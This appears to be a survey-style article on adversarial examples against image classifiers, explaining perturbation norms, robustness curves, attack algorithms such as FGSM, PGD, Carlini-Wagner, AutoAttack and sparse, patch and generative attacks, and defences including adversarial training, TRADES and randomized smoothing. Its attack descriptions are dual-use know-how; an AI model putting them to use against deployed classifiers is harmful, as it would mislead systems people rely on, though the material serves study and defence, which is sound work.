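# Defences against adversarial examples across perturbation sizes and attack types

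## What adversarial examples are and how their size is measured

An adversarial example is an input that someone has deliberately changed so that a machine-learning model gets it wrong. The input is usually a photograph. *Most Convolutional Networks Suffer from Small Adversarial Perturbations* (2026) illustrates this with a picture of a panda that a network identifies correctly. An attacker then changes the pixel values slightly, in a pattern computed to mislead the network, and it gives a different answer, though a person may see no difference. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (Carlini, Athalye and colleagues, 2019) mentions malware detectors, spam filters and voice assistants as other systems with the same weakness.

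Researchers have proposed defences for over a decade, and most target one kind of change at one size. An attacker can make a larger change or a different kind of change. It is hard to ask whether a defence still helps in those cases without a way to measure the size of a change, and measuring it is less simple than it sounds.

Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues introduced the term "adversarial examples" in *Intriguing properties of neural networks* (2013). They treated an image as a list x of colour values, each scaled to run from 0 to 1, and a classifier as a function f that assigns x one label from a fixed set. For each image, they chose a wrong label and searched for the smallest change r that made f(x + r) equal to that label while keeping every value of x + r between 0 and 1. The search succeeded on every image they tried, in networks ranging from small digit readers to AlexNet, a well-known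 photo classifier of the time.

They also compared these computed changes with random noise. A classifier was still right 51% of the time when noise made handwritten digits hardly readable, but computed changes about one-sixteenth as large reduced accuracy to zero. So the direction of a change matters a great deal, and a model's tolerance of random noise is a poor guide to its tolerance of an attack.

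### What the attacker knows and may do

A threat model specifies what the attacker wants, what they know and which changes they may make. The attacker may want any wrong label (an untargeted attack) or one particular wrong label (a targeted attack). The main division by knowledge is between white-box attacks, in which the attacker has the complete model, including its parameters, and black-box attacks, in which the attacker can at most send inputs and see the outputs. NIST (2025), the US standards agency, uses the same division in its taxonomy of attacks.

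An attacker without access to the target model can also use a transferred attack, which means building adversarial examples against another model and trying them on the target. Among the digit classifiers of Szegedy and colleagues, examples that fooled one network every time fooled the others in 2% to 87% of cases. *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* (Carlini and Wagner, 2016) points out that an attacker who has no similar model and can only query the target can train a substitute on its answers and attack that.

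Most tests of defences assume a white-box attacker because, according to *Adversarial Alignment for LLMs Requires Simpler, Reproducible, and More Measurable Objectives* (2025), full access allows the strongest attacks and so the most accurate measurement. A defence that survives white-box attacks will also survive black-box attacks, but the reverse is not necessarily true.

The changes the attacker may make also need a limit, because an attacker who could replace the whole picture would always win and nobody would learn anything. The usual limit is a budget, written ε, which is the largest perturbation allowed under a stated measure of size. Carlini and colleagues insist that critics respect this limit. If a defence is claimed to be robust up to a certain size in one measure, an attack that succeeds with a larger change, or with a small change in another measure, does not refute the claim.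 They add that such an attack is still worth knowing about because it suggests that the defence may be of limited use in practice.

### Four ways to measure a change

Write δ for the perturbation, the list of amounts by which the attacker changes each value. The measures in common use are the Lp norms, which share one formula:

‖δ‖ₚ = (Σᵢ |δᵢ|ᵖ)^(1/p)

An Lp-bounded attacker may use any δ with ‖δ‖ₚ ≤ ε, provided that every value of x + δ stays between 0 and 1. Setting p = 1 gives the L1 norm, which is the sum of the sizes of all the changes, and p = 2 gives L2, the Euclidean length. As p grows without limit, the formula approaches the size of the largest single change, which is L∞. L0 counts how many values differ at all. It does not strictly come from the formula, but researchers group it with the other norms. A colour pixel consists of three values (red, green and blue), and Carlini and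 Wagner count pixels rather than values, so the same change can have an L0 size of 1 or 3 depending on the author.

Most experiments use one of two image collections, CIFAR-10 or ImageNet. CIFAR-10 has small colour pictures in ten classes, each with 32 × 32 pixels and 3,072 colour values. ImageNet has larger photographs in a thousand classes. Image files store each colour value as a whole number from 0 to 255, so L∞ budgets are written as fractions of 255. A budget of 8/255 lets the attacker move every value by up to eight steps. *Adversarial Frontiers* (Scionis, Melis and colleagues, 2026) gives the usual test budgets for L1, L2 and L∞; L0 has no established one. The last two columns of the table give the sizes of two changes to a CIFAR-10 picture, one that moves all 3,072 values by 8/255 and one that turns a single pixel from black to white.

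| Norm | What it measures | Usual budget, CIFAR-10 | Usual budget, ImageNet | All values moved by 8/255 | One pixel, black to white |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| L0 | number of values changed | none established | none established | 3,072 | 3 (one pixel) |
| L1 | sum of the changes | 12 | 40 | about 96 | 3 |
| L2 | Euclidean length | 0.5 | 3.0 | about 1.74 | about 1.73 |
| L∞ | largest single change | 8/255 (0.031) | 4/255 (0.016) | 8/255 | 1 |

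The faint shift and the white pixel are almost exactly the same size in L2 (√3072 × 8/255 versus √3), even though the shift is dense, changing the whole image slightly, and the other is sparse, changing a single pixel. The white pixel is 32 times larger in L∞ but 32 times smaller in L1. By the usual limits, the faint shift is just within the L∞ limit but eight times the L1 limit, while the white pixel is a quarter of the L1 limit but far above the L∞ limit. Both are more than three times the L2 limit. Calling a perturbation "small" is therefore meaningful only when the norm is specified.

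Su, Vargas and Sakurai (2017) found in *One Pixel Attack for Fooling Deep Neural Networks* that changing one pixel was enough to alter the network's classification of 68.36% of CIFAR-10 test images.

On CIFAR-10, an attacker who spreads the L2 budget of 0.5 evenly can change each value by a little over two steps out of 255. An attacker who concentrates it on one pixel can change each of its three colours by about 74 steps. The L1 budget of 12 allows a change of about one step per value if spread evenly, or is enough to turn four pixels from black to white. Croce and Hein (2021), in *Mind the Box*, describe the changes that L1 attacks produce as very sparse, with most of the image effectively untouched. The gap between the norms is wider on ImageNet. At the common picture size of 224 × 224 pixels, changing every value by the permitted 4/255 gives an L2 size of about 6, twice the L2 budget,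 and an L1 size of about 2,360, some 59 times the L1 budget. Each of the three budgets therefore allows a different set of changes to the picture, and these sets overlap only in part.

None of the norms closely matches human vision either. A slight rotation of a picture is nearly invisible but changes so many pixel values that its Lp size is large, as *Is current research on adversarial robustness addressing the right problem?* (2022) illustrates. Erasing a few important edges can change what a person sees even when the Lp size is small. Carlini and colleagues concede that the Lp threat model is highly limited and does not match real threats well, but they defend it as an exercise, arguing that a model that fails against Lp-bounded changes will almost certainly fail against realistic ones too. This argument supports using Lp tests to rule out defences, but not to conclude that a defence that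 passes is safe.

### Robust accuracy and the robustness curve

Clean accuracy is the share of unattacked inputs that a model classifies correctly. Robust accuracy is the share it still classifies correctly under every perturbation the threat model allows. Nobody can try all of these perturbations, and Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues (2020), in *RobustBench*, a public leaderboard of defences, note that computing the exact figure is NP-hard even for very small networks. For large networks it is out of reach in practice, so researchers estimate robust accuracy by running attacks. An attack that finds a bad perturbation proves that the model fails on that input, but one that finds nothing may just be weak. The estimate is therefore an upper bound, which a better attack can only lower. Mathematical proofs give lower bounds, often well below the true value.

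A single robust accuracy also belongs to a single budget. Let δ*(x) be the smallest perturbation that makes the model misclassify x, taken as zero if the model is already wrong. The robustness curve is then

ρ(ε) = the share of test inputs x with ‖δ*(x)‖ₚ > ε

A robustness curve starts at the clean accuracy when ε is 0 and cannot rise as ε grows, since a larger budget includes every perturbation that a smaller one allows. *Adversarial Robustness Curves* (2019) proposed replacing accuracy figures at a single ε with these curves.

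An undefended network's accuracy can fall steeply as the perturbation budget grows. Hou and Liu (2026), in *Towards One-for-All Robustness Across a Continuum of Threat Levels*, trained an ordinary CIFAR-10 classifier and tested it under L∞ attacks of increasing size. It scored 95.09% with no attack, 57.86% at 1/255, 8.94% at 2/255, 0.14% at 4/255 and 0.00% at 8/255. Testing at a single budget would hide this decline, since the model classifies more than half of the attacked images correctly at 1/255, and at 8/255 it is indistinguishable from a model that fails under even the smallest perturbations.

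Comparing two defences is harder still, because their curves can cross. Risse, Göpfert and Göpfert (2020), in *How to compare adversarial robustness of classifiers from a global perspective*, compared several small CIFAR-10 models under L∞ attack. One used adversarial training, which trains on attacked inputs made afresh against the model's current weights, and another was trained with a "robust loss". At 1/255 the adversarially trained model had the higher robust accuracy, 62% against 57%. At 4/255 it had the lower, 32% against 43%, and at 8/255 it had 8% against 27%. They also proved that, for any two sets of budgets with no member in common, one can construct data and two classifiers such that one classifier is more robust at every budget in the first set and the other at every budget in the second.

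Reporting results for only one budget can therefore unintentionally make a defence look better than it is. Risse and colleagues found that 12 of 22 robustness papers at three large conferences in 2019 and 2020 did this. Scionis and colleagues object that current benchmarks still rank models at one budget per norm. When they re-ranked 20 CIFAR-10 defences over a range of L2 budgets, 17 moved by at least five places. Some of that movement probably means little, since a tiny difference can change a defence's rank. Two of the defences were 0.2 percentage points apart at the usual L2 budget, which is two images out of the thousand tested. The crossings in the older experiment are much too wide to be explained by such small differences.

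### Changes that alter the right answer

A curve can be extended to any perturbation budget, but at some point the perturbation changes what the picture shows. A perturbation is label-preserving if a person would still give the changed input its original label, and label-changing if not. In *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations*, Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues (2020) make this precise with a "labelling oracle", an imagined function that returns the label people would give to any input, or indicates that the input has no sensible label. Each picture then has a smallest perturbation that would lead people to put it in a different class.

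Size alone does not determine whether a perturbation changes what an image shows. In one illustration, a change with an L2 size of 19 replaces a goldfinch in an ImageNet photograph with a pineapple, while random noise of the same L2 size leaves the bird in place. That size is six times the usual ImageNet budget, so the example does not show that the usual budget is too large. On handwritten digits, a much smaller change can be enough. In another example, changing 20 pixels turned a 3 into a 5.

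A perturbation large enough to turn a picture of a 3 into a 5 changes the correct label. A model that still answers "3" is then wrong, but the standard calculation of robust accuracy compares its answer with the original label and counts it as correct. The calculation is therefore sound only if every perturbation within the budget preserves the label. Croce and colleagues state that the usual budgets were chosen with this in mind, though Risse and colleagues found no published reasons for the particular values.

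Addepalli, Jain and colleagues (2022) give a rough guide to L∞ perturbations of CIFAR-10 images in *Scaling Adversarial Training to Large Perturbation Bounds*. They regard perturbations of 8/255 as imperceptible, so the label is safe. At 16/255, some images look unchanged, while others have partly turned into something else, such as a frog that has begun to resemble a deer. At 32/255, the changes are plain to see and in many cases alter the label, and they conclude that robustness at that size has no practical relevance. These bands are approximate because they come from looking at example images. The effect of a perturbation of a given size also depends on the image's contrast, the model under attack and the type of attack. Large perturbations computed from the gradients of a robust model tend to resemble the wrong class, whereas random search can produce equally large ones that leave the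 image recognisable.

### Larger sizes and other types

A defence built for one budget may not carry over to larger budgets in the same norm. Hou and Liu treat this as an open challenge and ask for one model that does well across a range of sizes. A good answer covers both how fast accuracy falls beyond the training budget and up to what size it should stay high, given that larger perturbations more often change the correct label.

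A defence against one type of change may or may not carry over to others, for example from dense to sparse perturbations. *Laundering AI Authority with Adversarial Examples* (2026) states that adversarial training "does not transfer across threat models". Geometry does guarantee a little transfer. No change to a single value can be larger than the L2 or L1 norm of the whole perturbation, so a model that withstands every L∞ perturbation up to 8/255 also withstands every L2 or L1 perturbation up to 8/255. But 8/255 is about 0.03, one-sixteenth of the usual L2 budget and less than one three-hundredth of the usual L1 budget. Protection against larger L2 or L1 perturbations depends on what the model has learned.

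## Attack families and how each spreads its changes

An attack is a search for a perturbation, and there are two ways to set up the search. A fixed-budget attack takes ε as given and looks for the most damaging change within it:

maximise L(x + δ, y) subject to ‖δ‖ₚ ≤ ε

Here L is the loss, the number that training reduces. It is high when the model gives the correct label y a low probability. A minimum-norm attack looks instead for the smallest change that produces a wrong answer:

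minimise ‖δ‖ₚ subject to f(x + δ) ≠ y

A fixed-budget attack tests whether each picture can be changed enough to fool the model within one budget. A minimum-norm attack looks for the smallest change that fools the model on each picture, and the sizes of those changes trace the whole robustness curve in one run. Scionis and colleagues had to run AutoAttack, a standard test that covers one budget per run, at ten budgets for every model to get a curve. Neither approach is always stronger at a given budget. On 13 defences that Scionis and colleagues held out for testing, their largest combination of minimum-norm attacks beat AutoAttack by an average of 1.5 percentage points at the usual L2 budgets and lost to it by 0.2 points at the usual L∞ budgets.

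### Dense gradient attacks

The simplest attack takes a single step. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, called it the fast gradient sign method (FGSM):

x′ = x + ε · sign(∇ₓL(x, y))

The gradient ∇ₓL gives how fast the loss rises as each colour value increases. FGSM keeps only the sign of each entry and moves every colour value up or down by the full ε, so the change is as dense as possible.

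Such small changes work because they add up. Suppose a model computes a score as a weighted sum w·x over n values, with weights of average size m. Choosing δ = ε · sign(w) shifts the score by εmn, which grows with n although no single value moves by more than ε. A CIFAR-10 picture has 3072 values, so a budget of 8/255 allows a shift of about 96 times the average weight. With random signs, the changes would mostly cancel out. If the weights are of similar size, the typical shift would be about √3072 ≈ 55 times smaller, which is why noise does so little harm. This calculation is exact only for linear models, but Goodfellow and colleagues argue that neural networks are close enough to linear for it to apply to them too.

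"Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples" tested FGSM on MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, with ε = 0.25. One network misread 89.4% of the attacked digits, with an average confidence of 97.6%. A shift of a quarter of the full pixel range is easy to see, but people can still read the digits because they are practically black and white. On an ImageNet photograph, a shift equal to the smallest difference in pixel value that the image file can store was enough to fool a network, and it was too small for people to see.

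Projected gradient descent (PGD) repeats the FGSM step at a smaller size. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, made it the standard attack for both testing and training. Its L∞ version works as follows:

1. Start from a random point within ε of the original picture.
2. Compute the gradient of the loss at the current point.
3. Move every value by a small step α in the direction of its gradient's sign.
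4. Pull back any value that is now more than ε from the original, or outside the range from 0 to 1.
5. Return to step 2 until the steps run out.

In symbols, with Π for the pulling back (the projection):

xᵗ⁺¹ = Π(xᵗ + α · sign(∇ₓL(xᵗ, y)))

The L2 version moves along the gradient divided by its length, and the projection shrinks δ to length ε if it is longer than that. Values with larger gradients change more, so the perturbation is still dense but uneven.

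For CIFAR-10, Mądry and colleagues used ε = 8/255 and steps of 2/255. Their adversarially trained model scored 87.3% on clean images, 56.1% under FGSM, 50.0% under seven steps of PGD and 45.8% under twenty. Testing with FGSM alone would have overstated its robustness by about ten points. They also restarted PGD from 100,000 random points around each of several images and found that the final losses clustered tightly, so they conjectured that no attack using only gradients would do much better than PGD.

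L∞ attacks also have a natural limit on perturbation size. Mądry and colleagues point out that an attacker who may change every pixel value by more than 0.5 can turn any image a uniform grey.

Carlini and Wagner built minimum-norm attacks for L0, L2 and L∞. The L2 attack replaces the hard requirement of a wrong answer with a penalty. For an untargeted attack, it minimises

‖δ‖₂² + c · max(z_y − maxᵢ≠ᵧ zᵢ, 0)

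where the z are the logits, the raw scores that the model converts into probabilities. The penalty is positive while the correct label leads and zero once another label overtakes it, after which only the size of the change matters. If c is too small the attack fails, and if it is too large the change is bigger than it needs to be, so the attacker must repeat the search with several values of c for every picture. This is slow, but the resulting changes can be tiny. In one extreme case on ImageNet, Carlini and Wagner fooled a network by changing only the lowest-order bit of each pixel.

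Their penalty compares the correct label with the strongest incorrect one, whereas PGD usually maximises the cross-entropy loss, −log p_y, which depends only on the probability p_y of the correct label. *Sequential Difference Maximization* (Liu, Hu and colleagues, 2025) shows how this can mislead the search. In one failed attack on a CIFAR-10 picture, the correct label's probability fell to 30% but was still the highest, since the next label had 20%. A successful attack on the same picture left the correct label at 35%, which gives a lower loss, but another label had 57%. The paper's method first lowers p_y and then, in stages, lowers the probabilities of the weaker labels so that the strongest incorrect label's probability rises. Against five adversarially trained defences on two datasets, it produced error rates that were on average 1.6 to 3.8 points higher than those from four older gradient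 attacks with the same number of steps.

### AutoAttack

PGD can fail for reasons unrelated to a model's robustness. *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks* (Croce and Hein, 2020) identifies PGD's fixed step size and the cross-entropy loss as the main causes. Multiplying all of a model's logits by a thousand doesn't change its answers, but p_y then rounds to 1 and the gradient rounds to zero, so PGD has no direction to follow. This is gradient masking, in which a defence hides useful gradients although adversarial examples still exist.

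Croce and Hein therefore proposed the difference of logits ratio (DLR):

DLR = −(z_y − maxᵢ≠ᵧ zᵢ) / (z₍₁₎ − z₍₃₎)

where z₍₁₎ and z₍₃₎ are the highest and third-highest logits. Any common factor cancels. On one CIFAR-10 defence with vanishing gradients, their attack left 79.67% accuracy when it used cross-entropy and 41.16% when it used a targeted form of DLR.

AutoAttack combines four attacks and counts a picture as lost if any of them succeeds:

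- **APGD-CE** is PGD on cross-entropy with an automatic step size. The step starts at 2ε. At set checkpoints the attack halves it if fewer than three-quarters of the recent steps raised the loss, or if the best loss has stalled, and resumes from the best point so far.
- **Targeted APGD-DLR** runs the same search on the DLR loss, once for each of the nine highest-scoring wrong labels.
- **Targeted FAB** is a minimum-norm attack, again with nine target labels. It treats the boundary between the correct label and the target as locally flat and steps towards it.
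- **Square Attack** is a black-box attack that sees only the model's scores. It tries random square-shaped changes and keeps those that help, for up to 5,000 queries.

The three gradient attacks take 100 steps per run. Using different kinds of attack is useful because some defences stop one kind completely. One CIFAR-10 model kept all of its 79.28% clean accuracy under FAB but fell to 20.44% under Square Attack. Like other minimum-norm methods, FAB produces examples that lie almost exactly on the boundary between two labels, so a defence that behaves slightly differently on each run can undo them. Croce and Hein left FAB out when they tested randomised defences.

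AutoAttack also tests Mądry and colleagues' conjecture. It reduced the accuracy of one of their CIFAR-10 models to 44.04%, not far below the accuracy under PGD. PGD was therefore close to the best available attack on that model, though it can be much weaker than the best attack when a model masks its gradients.

### Sparse attacks

Tramèr and Boneh explain in *Adversarial Training and Robustness for Multiple Perturbations* why gradient steps work badly under the L1 norm. Let g be the gradient. Steepest descent picks the step v of size 1 that raises the loss fastest, which is the one with the largest v·g. Under L∞, every value may move by 1, so the best step is sign(g). Under L2, it is g/‖g‖₂. Under L1, however, all the values must share a total movement of 1. One unit of movement in value i raises the loss by |gᵢ|, so the best step puts all the movement into the value with the largest |gᵢ|.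 Each step therefore changes only one of the 3,072 values but requires a full gradient computation.

Their remedy is the Sparse L1 Descent attack (SLIDE). At each step it does the following:

1. Compute the gradient and keep only the values whose |gᵢ| is above a chosen percentile.
2. Move all of those values by the same amount, each in the direction of its gradient's sign, so that the movements add up to the step size.
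3. Project the perturbation back to an L1 size of at most ε.

With the percentile set at 99, for instance, SLIDE would change about 31 values of a CIFAR-10 picture at once. It skips values already at 0 or 1 that cannot move further in the required direction. Tramèr and Boneh found it stronger than one-value descent and about as strong as an L1 attack that needs more computation. Their CIFAR-10 budget was 2000/255, or about 7.8, below the now usual 12.

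The L0 norm is harder still. Adjusting a value that has already changed does not alter the count of changed values, so the count has no useful gradient. Cinà, Villani and colleagues (2024), in *σ-zero*, replace it with a smooth approximation:

Σᵢ δᵢ² / (δᵢ² + σ), with σ = 0.001

The minimum-norm attack estimates the number of changed values with a sum in which a change of 0.5 counts as 0.996, a change of 0.01 counts as 0.09 and no change counts as zero. It follows the gradient of this sum, divided by the number of values, plus a loss that is zero once the model is wrong.

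The approximation alone leaves tiny changes all over the picture, so σ-zero resets every change below a threshold to zero after each step. The threshold starts at 0.3. It rises while the model is wrong, which makes the perturbation sparser, and falls while the model is right. Because the misclassification loss becomes zero once the attack succeeds, σ-zero avoids the repeated search over c that Carlini and Wagner's method needs.

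σ-zero needed to change a median of 11 to 32 of a picture's 3,072 values to fool four adversarially trained CIFAR-10 models. On four ImageNet models, the median was 3 to 23 out of about 150,000. These medians slightly overstate the attack's strength, because pictures that a model already gets wrong count as zero. Cinà and colleagues also compared σ-zero with fixed-budget L0 attacks at budgets from 24 to 150 values, and it had the higher success rate in 17 of 18 comparisons. A person would probably notice a couple of dozen off-colour specks on a 32 × 32 picture, but they are easy to overlook on a large photograph.

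### Patches

A patch attack allows any change inside a small region and none outside it. If the mask m is 1 inside the region and 0 elsewhere, and p is the content of the patch, the attacked picture is

x′ = (1 − m) · x + m · p

A patch attack is limited by the area it can change. There is no standard size, though a few per cent of the picture is common. On a 224 × 224 photograph, a 50 × 50 patch covers 5% of the area and 7,500 colour values, each of which can take any value in the allowed range. The change is therefore sparse, but far outside the usual L2 and L∞ budgets.

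The attacker finds the patch p by following gradients, often averaged over many pictures and positions so that one patch works almost anywhere. People see the patch at once and may take it for a sticker. Early examples included patches on stop signs and altered spectacle frames. In *Testing Robustness Against Unforeseen Adversaries*, Kang, Sun and colleagues (2019) object that such attacks are awkward as general tests because they apply only to particular kinds of image and require someone to make a physical object.

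### Spatial attacks

Spatial attacks move a picture's colours around without changing them. The simplest rotates and shifts the whole picture. Tramèr and Boneh allowed rotations of up to 30 degrees and shifts of up to three pixels in each direction. That gives only 49 whole-pixel shifts, so the attacker can try every shift at each of a list of angles without needing a gradient. With 31 angles, there would be 1,519 versions to test. A 30-degree tilt is obvious, but people can usually still recognise the object.

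An elastic attack moves different parts of the picture in different directions. *Transfer of Adversarial Robustness Between Perturbation Types* (Kang, Sun and colleagues, 2019) describes a version in which each position (i, j) receives the colour that was at (i, j) + V(i, j) in the original, where V is a flow field, a map of small displacements. V is a blurred copy of another map, W, which displaces each pixel by at most ε pixels in each direction. The blurring makes neighbouring pixels move together. The attacker uses PGD to search over W.

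Kang and colleagues used displacements of 0.25 to 16 pixels on ImageNet photographs. The smallest are hard to see, and the largest visibly warp the object. The team was not confident that even 100 steps of PGD found the worst flow field, so the measured accuracy under this attack may be too high.

### Limits set in another space

An attacker can also convert the picture into another form and limit the change there. The JPEG image format describes each small block of a picture as a mixture of wave patterns and stores the strength of each pattern as a coefficient. The JPEG attack in the same paper by Kang and colleagues requires

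‖JPEG(x) − JPEG(x′)‖∞ ≤ ε

where JPEG(x) is the list of coefficients, and their sizes ran from about 0.03 to 1. Changing one coefficient alters a whole block of pixels, so the result is dense and, at the larger sizes, visibly patterned.

*Testing Robustness Against Unforeseen Adversaries* adds attacks that draw fog, snow or striped noise (Gabor noise) over a picture and optimise settings such as the direction and brightness of the snowflakes. Randomly drawn versions hardly affected the classifiers. Optimised snowflakes were fainter but did more harm than heavy random snow.

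These sizes can't be compared with an L∞ budget or with each other, so Kang and colleagues match the attacks by their effect. For each attack, the range starts at the largest size at which a model trained against that attack loses almost no accuracy. It ends at the size where such a model falls below 25% accuracy or the pictures begin to confuse people. The choice of range affects any claim about transfer. In their other paper, they deliberately chose unbalanced ranges, which made the L1 and elastic attacks look stronger than they did over the full ranges.

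Colour attacks limit how different the colours look to a person. Some measure the difference with formulas fitted to human colour vision, which allow larger numerical changes where the eye is less sensitive. Others recolour the picture consistently, for example by changing every pixel of one shade to the same new shade.

Perceptual attacks extend the idea from colour to the whole image. They pass both pictures through a trained network and limit the distance between its internal responses, written φ:

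‖φ(x) − φ(x′)‖₂ ≤ ε

Unlike the Lp norms, this measure can give a small distance for a slight shift or change of texture. But the measure is itself a neural network, so an attacker may find changes that have a small distance yet look large to a person. The budgets also depend on which network supplies φ.

### Attacks made with generative models

Unrestricted attacks do not require the image to stay close to an original. The attacker uses a generative model G, which turns a list of numbers z into an image, and searches for a z where a person would label G(z) correctly but the classifier would not. Kang and colleagues considered the early versions poor general tests because those built on variational autoencoders were weak and needed simple images, while those built on generative adversarial networks inherited the instability of these networks.

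More recent attacks mostly use diffusion models, which produce an image by removing noise in many small steps. At some of these steps, the attacker uses the classifier's gradient to move the image towards a wrong label while the model makes it more plausible. Another method turns a real photograph partly into noise, alters it in that state and regenerates it. The changes affect the whole picture, for example its lighting or background, and a viewer who has not seen the original may have no reason to suspect them. No perturbation budget guarantees that the new picture still shows what the attacker says it shows, so somebody has to check.

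### Attacks that mix two types

An attacker with several attack types can choose whichever works on each picture. Union accuracy is the share of pictures that the model classifies correctly under every type. Tramèr and Boneh also consider an attacker who blends two types, using a fraction β of the budget for one and 1 − β for the other, for example by combining a smaller rotation with fainter L∞ noise.

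An attacker gains nothing by blending two Lp attacks against a linear classifier. If the full budget of one attack can move the score by a and that of the other by b, a blend that uses a fraction β of the first budget and 1 − β of the second moves it by at most βa + (1 − β)b, which never exceeds the larger of a and b. Tramèr and Boneh found much the same in the CIFAR-10 networks they trained. But they proved that a blend of L∞ noise and rotation can be stronger than either alone, even against a linear classifier, and they observed the same in trained networks. A good union accuracy therefore does not guarantee safety against combinations of the same attacks.

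| Family | Quantity bounded | Typical budget | Dense or sparse | Visibility | Most common defence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| L∞ (FGSM, PGD) | largest change to any value | 8/255 on CIFAR-10, 4/255 on ImageNet | dense | usually none | adversarial training with PGD |
| L2 (PGD, Carlini-Wagner) | Euclidean length | 0.5 on CIFAR-10, 3.0 on ImageNet | dense but uneven | usually none | adversarial training |
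| L1 (SLIDE) | sum of changes | 12 on CIFAR-10, 40 on ImageNet | sparse | scattered specks | adversarial training |
| L0 (σ-zero) | number of values changed | none agreed; tests use 24 to 150 values | sparse | specks, easily missed on large photographs | adversarial training |
| Patch | area of one region | none agreed; often a few per cent | sparse, in one place | obvious | masking parts of the picture |
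| Rotation and translation | angle and shift | 30 degrees, 3 pixels | dense | obvious, object still clear | training on rotated and shifted pictures |
| Elastic flow | displacement of pixels | 0.25 to 16 pixels in tests | dense | none to obvious warping | adversarial training |
| JPEG | largest change to a coefficient | 0.03 to 1 in tests | dense | patterned at large sizes | adversarial training |
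| Colour and perceptual | colour difference or network distance | none agreed | dense | low by design | adversarial training |
| Generative | often nothing beyond plausibility | none agreed | dense | looks like an ordinary picture | none established |

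## The usual defences and what each one assumes

Anyone building a defence must first decide what it should withstand. In *PatchCleanser*, Xiang, Mahloujifar and Mittal (2021) assume that the defender has a cautious estimate of the attacker's patch size. They note that defences against Lp perturbations make the same kind of assumption, since the defender needs to know the norm and the size in advance. Each of the usual defences relies on its assumption at a particular step, and identifying that step makes it fairly easy to see which perturbations the defence does not cover.

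### Adversarial training

Mądry and colleagues write adversarial training as one problem inside another:

min over θ of E[ max over δ in S of L(θ, x + δ, y) ]

Here θ stands for the model's weights, E for the average over the training pictures and S for the set of allowed perturbations. The inner maximum is an attack on the current model, and the outer minimum is ordinary training on the results. One round for CIFAR-10 goes as follows:

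1. Take a batch of training pictures.
2. Run seven steps of PGD on each picture against the current weights, within ε = 8/255.
3. Compute the loss on the attacked pictures, using their original labels, and adjust the weights to reduce it.
4. Take the next batch and attack again, because the old perturbations may no longer fool the new weights.

Changing the weights in step 3 also changes which perturbation is worst, so it isn't obvious that the step reduces the worst-case loss. Danskin's theorem, from optimisation, shows that for smooth functions the gradient at the worst perturbation gives a valid direction for reducing the maximum. The theorem does not strictly apply here, because neural networks are not quite smooth and PGD finds only an approximate maximum, but Mądry and colleagues saw the loss on attacked pictures fall steadily.

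The inner attack has to be strong. Training with FGSM at a large ε made the network overfit to the narrow set of examples that FGSM produces, leaving it with no robustness to PGD. The network also has to be large. Small networks that could learn the ordinary task gave the same answer to every picture when trained against PGD. The method is slow because every PGD step needs its own gradient. Zhang, Xing and colleagues (2019), in *Theoretically Principled Trade-off between Robustness and Accuracy*, say it usually takes more than ten times as long as ordinary training.

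S sets both the size and the type of perturbation used in training. Perturbations outside S do not affect the training loss, so if a model trained at 8/255 also resists perturbations of 12/255, or large changes to a few pixels, that resistance is a by-product of training.

One remedy is to put a larger set into the formula, or several sets, as later experiments do, but the objective treats the original label as the only correct answer everywhere in S. When a change of 16/255 makes a frog look partly like a deer, training still penalises every answer except "frog". Addepalli and colleagues attribute a large loss of clean accuracy to this conflict.

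### TRADES

The most widely used variant of adversarial training comes from Zhang and colleagues, who call it TRADES. They start from the observation that a model can fail on an attacked picture for two reasons. Either it was already wrong about the clean picture, or it was right but the picture lies within ε of the decision boundary, where the model's answer changes. The two cases don't overlap, so

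robust error = natural error + boundary error

Lowering one of the two parts can raise the other. Zhang and colleagues imagine inputs spread evenly along a line from 0 to 1, with a label that switches between negative and positive every ε. A classifier that follows the labels exactly has no natural error, but every input is within ε of a switch, so its robust error is 100%. A classifier that always answers "positive" is wrong half the time, with or without an attacker, so its robust error is only 50%.

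TRADES gives each part its own term in the loss:

L(f(x), y) + (1/λ) · max over ‖δ‖ ≤ ε of L(f(x), f(x + δ))

In this formula, f(x) is the model's full list of probabilities. The first term rewards correct answers on clean pictures. The second penalises any change in the output when the picture changes, usually measured by the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which describes how far one probability distribution is from another.

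The inner attack therefore searches for the perturbation that moves the model's output furthest from its output on the clean picture, without using the correct label. At the clean picture, the difference and its gradient are both zero, so TRADES adds a tiny random offset before starting the search. Because the second term doesn't need labels, unlabelled pictures can contribute to it.

The weight 1/λ controls the trade-off between clean and robust accuracy, with larger values favouring robustness. Zhang and colleagues trained a modest CIFAR-10 network at several weights and attacked it with 20 steps of PGD at about 8/255. With a weight of 0.1, it had 91.3% clean accuracy and 26.5% robust accuracy. A weight of 1 gave 87.0% and 44.7%, and a weight of 5 gave 81.7% and 50.6%. Later methods have higher scores but still involve the same adjustable trade-off.

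Like PGD training, TRADES uses the budget ε in the projection that keeps the attack within bounds. Raising 1/λ makes predictions more stable within that budget, but it doesn't replace a larger ε, because the loss has no term for perturbations beyond the budget.

### Randomized smoothing

Adversarial training gives no proof that a stronger attack would fail. Randomized smoothing does, for a certified radius around each picture. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, start with any classifier f, called the base classifier, and build a second one from it:

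1. Make many copies of the picture and add independent Gaussian noise, with standard deviation σ, to every colour value of each copy.
2. Classify all the copies with f.
3. Return the most common label, or abstain if its lead over the runner-up could be due to chance.

Let p be the probability that f gives the winning label to a noisy copy. The smoothed classifier's answer then stays the same under every perturbation with an L2 size below

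R = σ · Φ⁻¹(p)

where Φ(z) is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below z, and Φ⁻¹ is its inverse.

The proof considers the worst base classifier that fits what is known. The noisy copies form a cloud around x, and an attacker who adds δ moves the centre of the cloud. All that the defender knows about f is that it gives the right label to a share p of the original cloud. For the moved cloud, the worst possible f makes its errors where that cloud is densest relative to the original one, which means everywhere beyond a flat boundary at right angles to δ. Even then the right label keeps a share of

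Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) − ‖δ‖₂/σ)

which is above one half, and so still a majority, exactly when ‖δ‖₂ is below σΦ⁻¹(p).

If σ = 0.5 and p = 0.99, then Φ⁻¹(p) is about 2.33 and R is about 1.16, more than twice the usual CIFAR-10 budget of 0.5. At worst, a perturbation at that budget reduces the right label's share from 99% to 91%.

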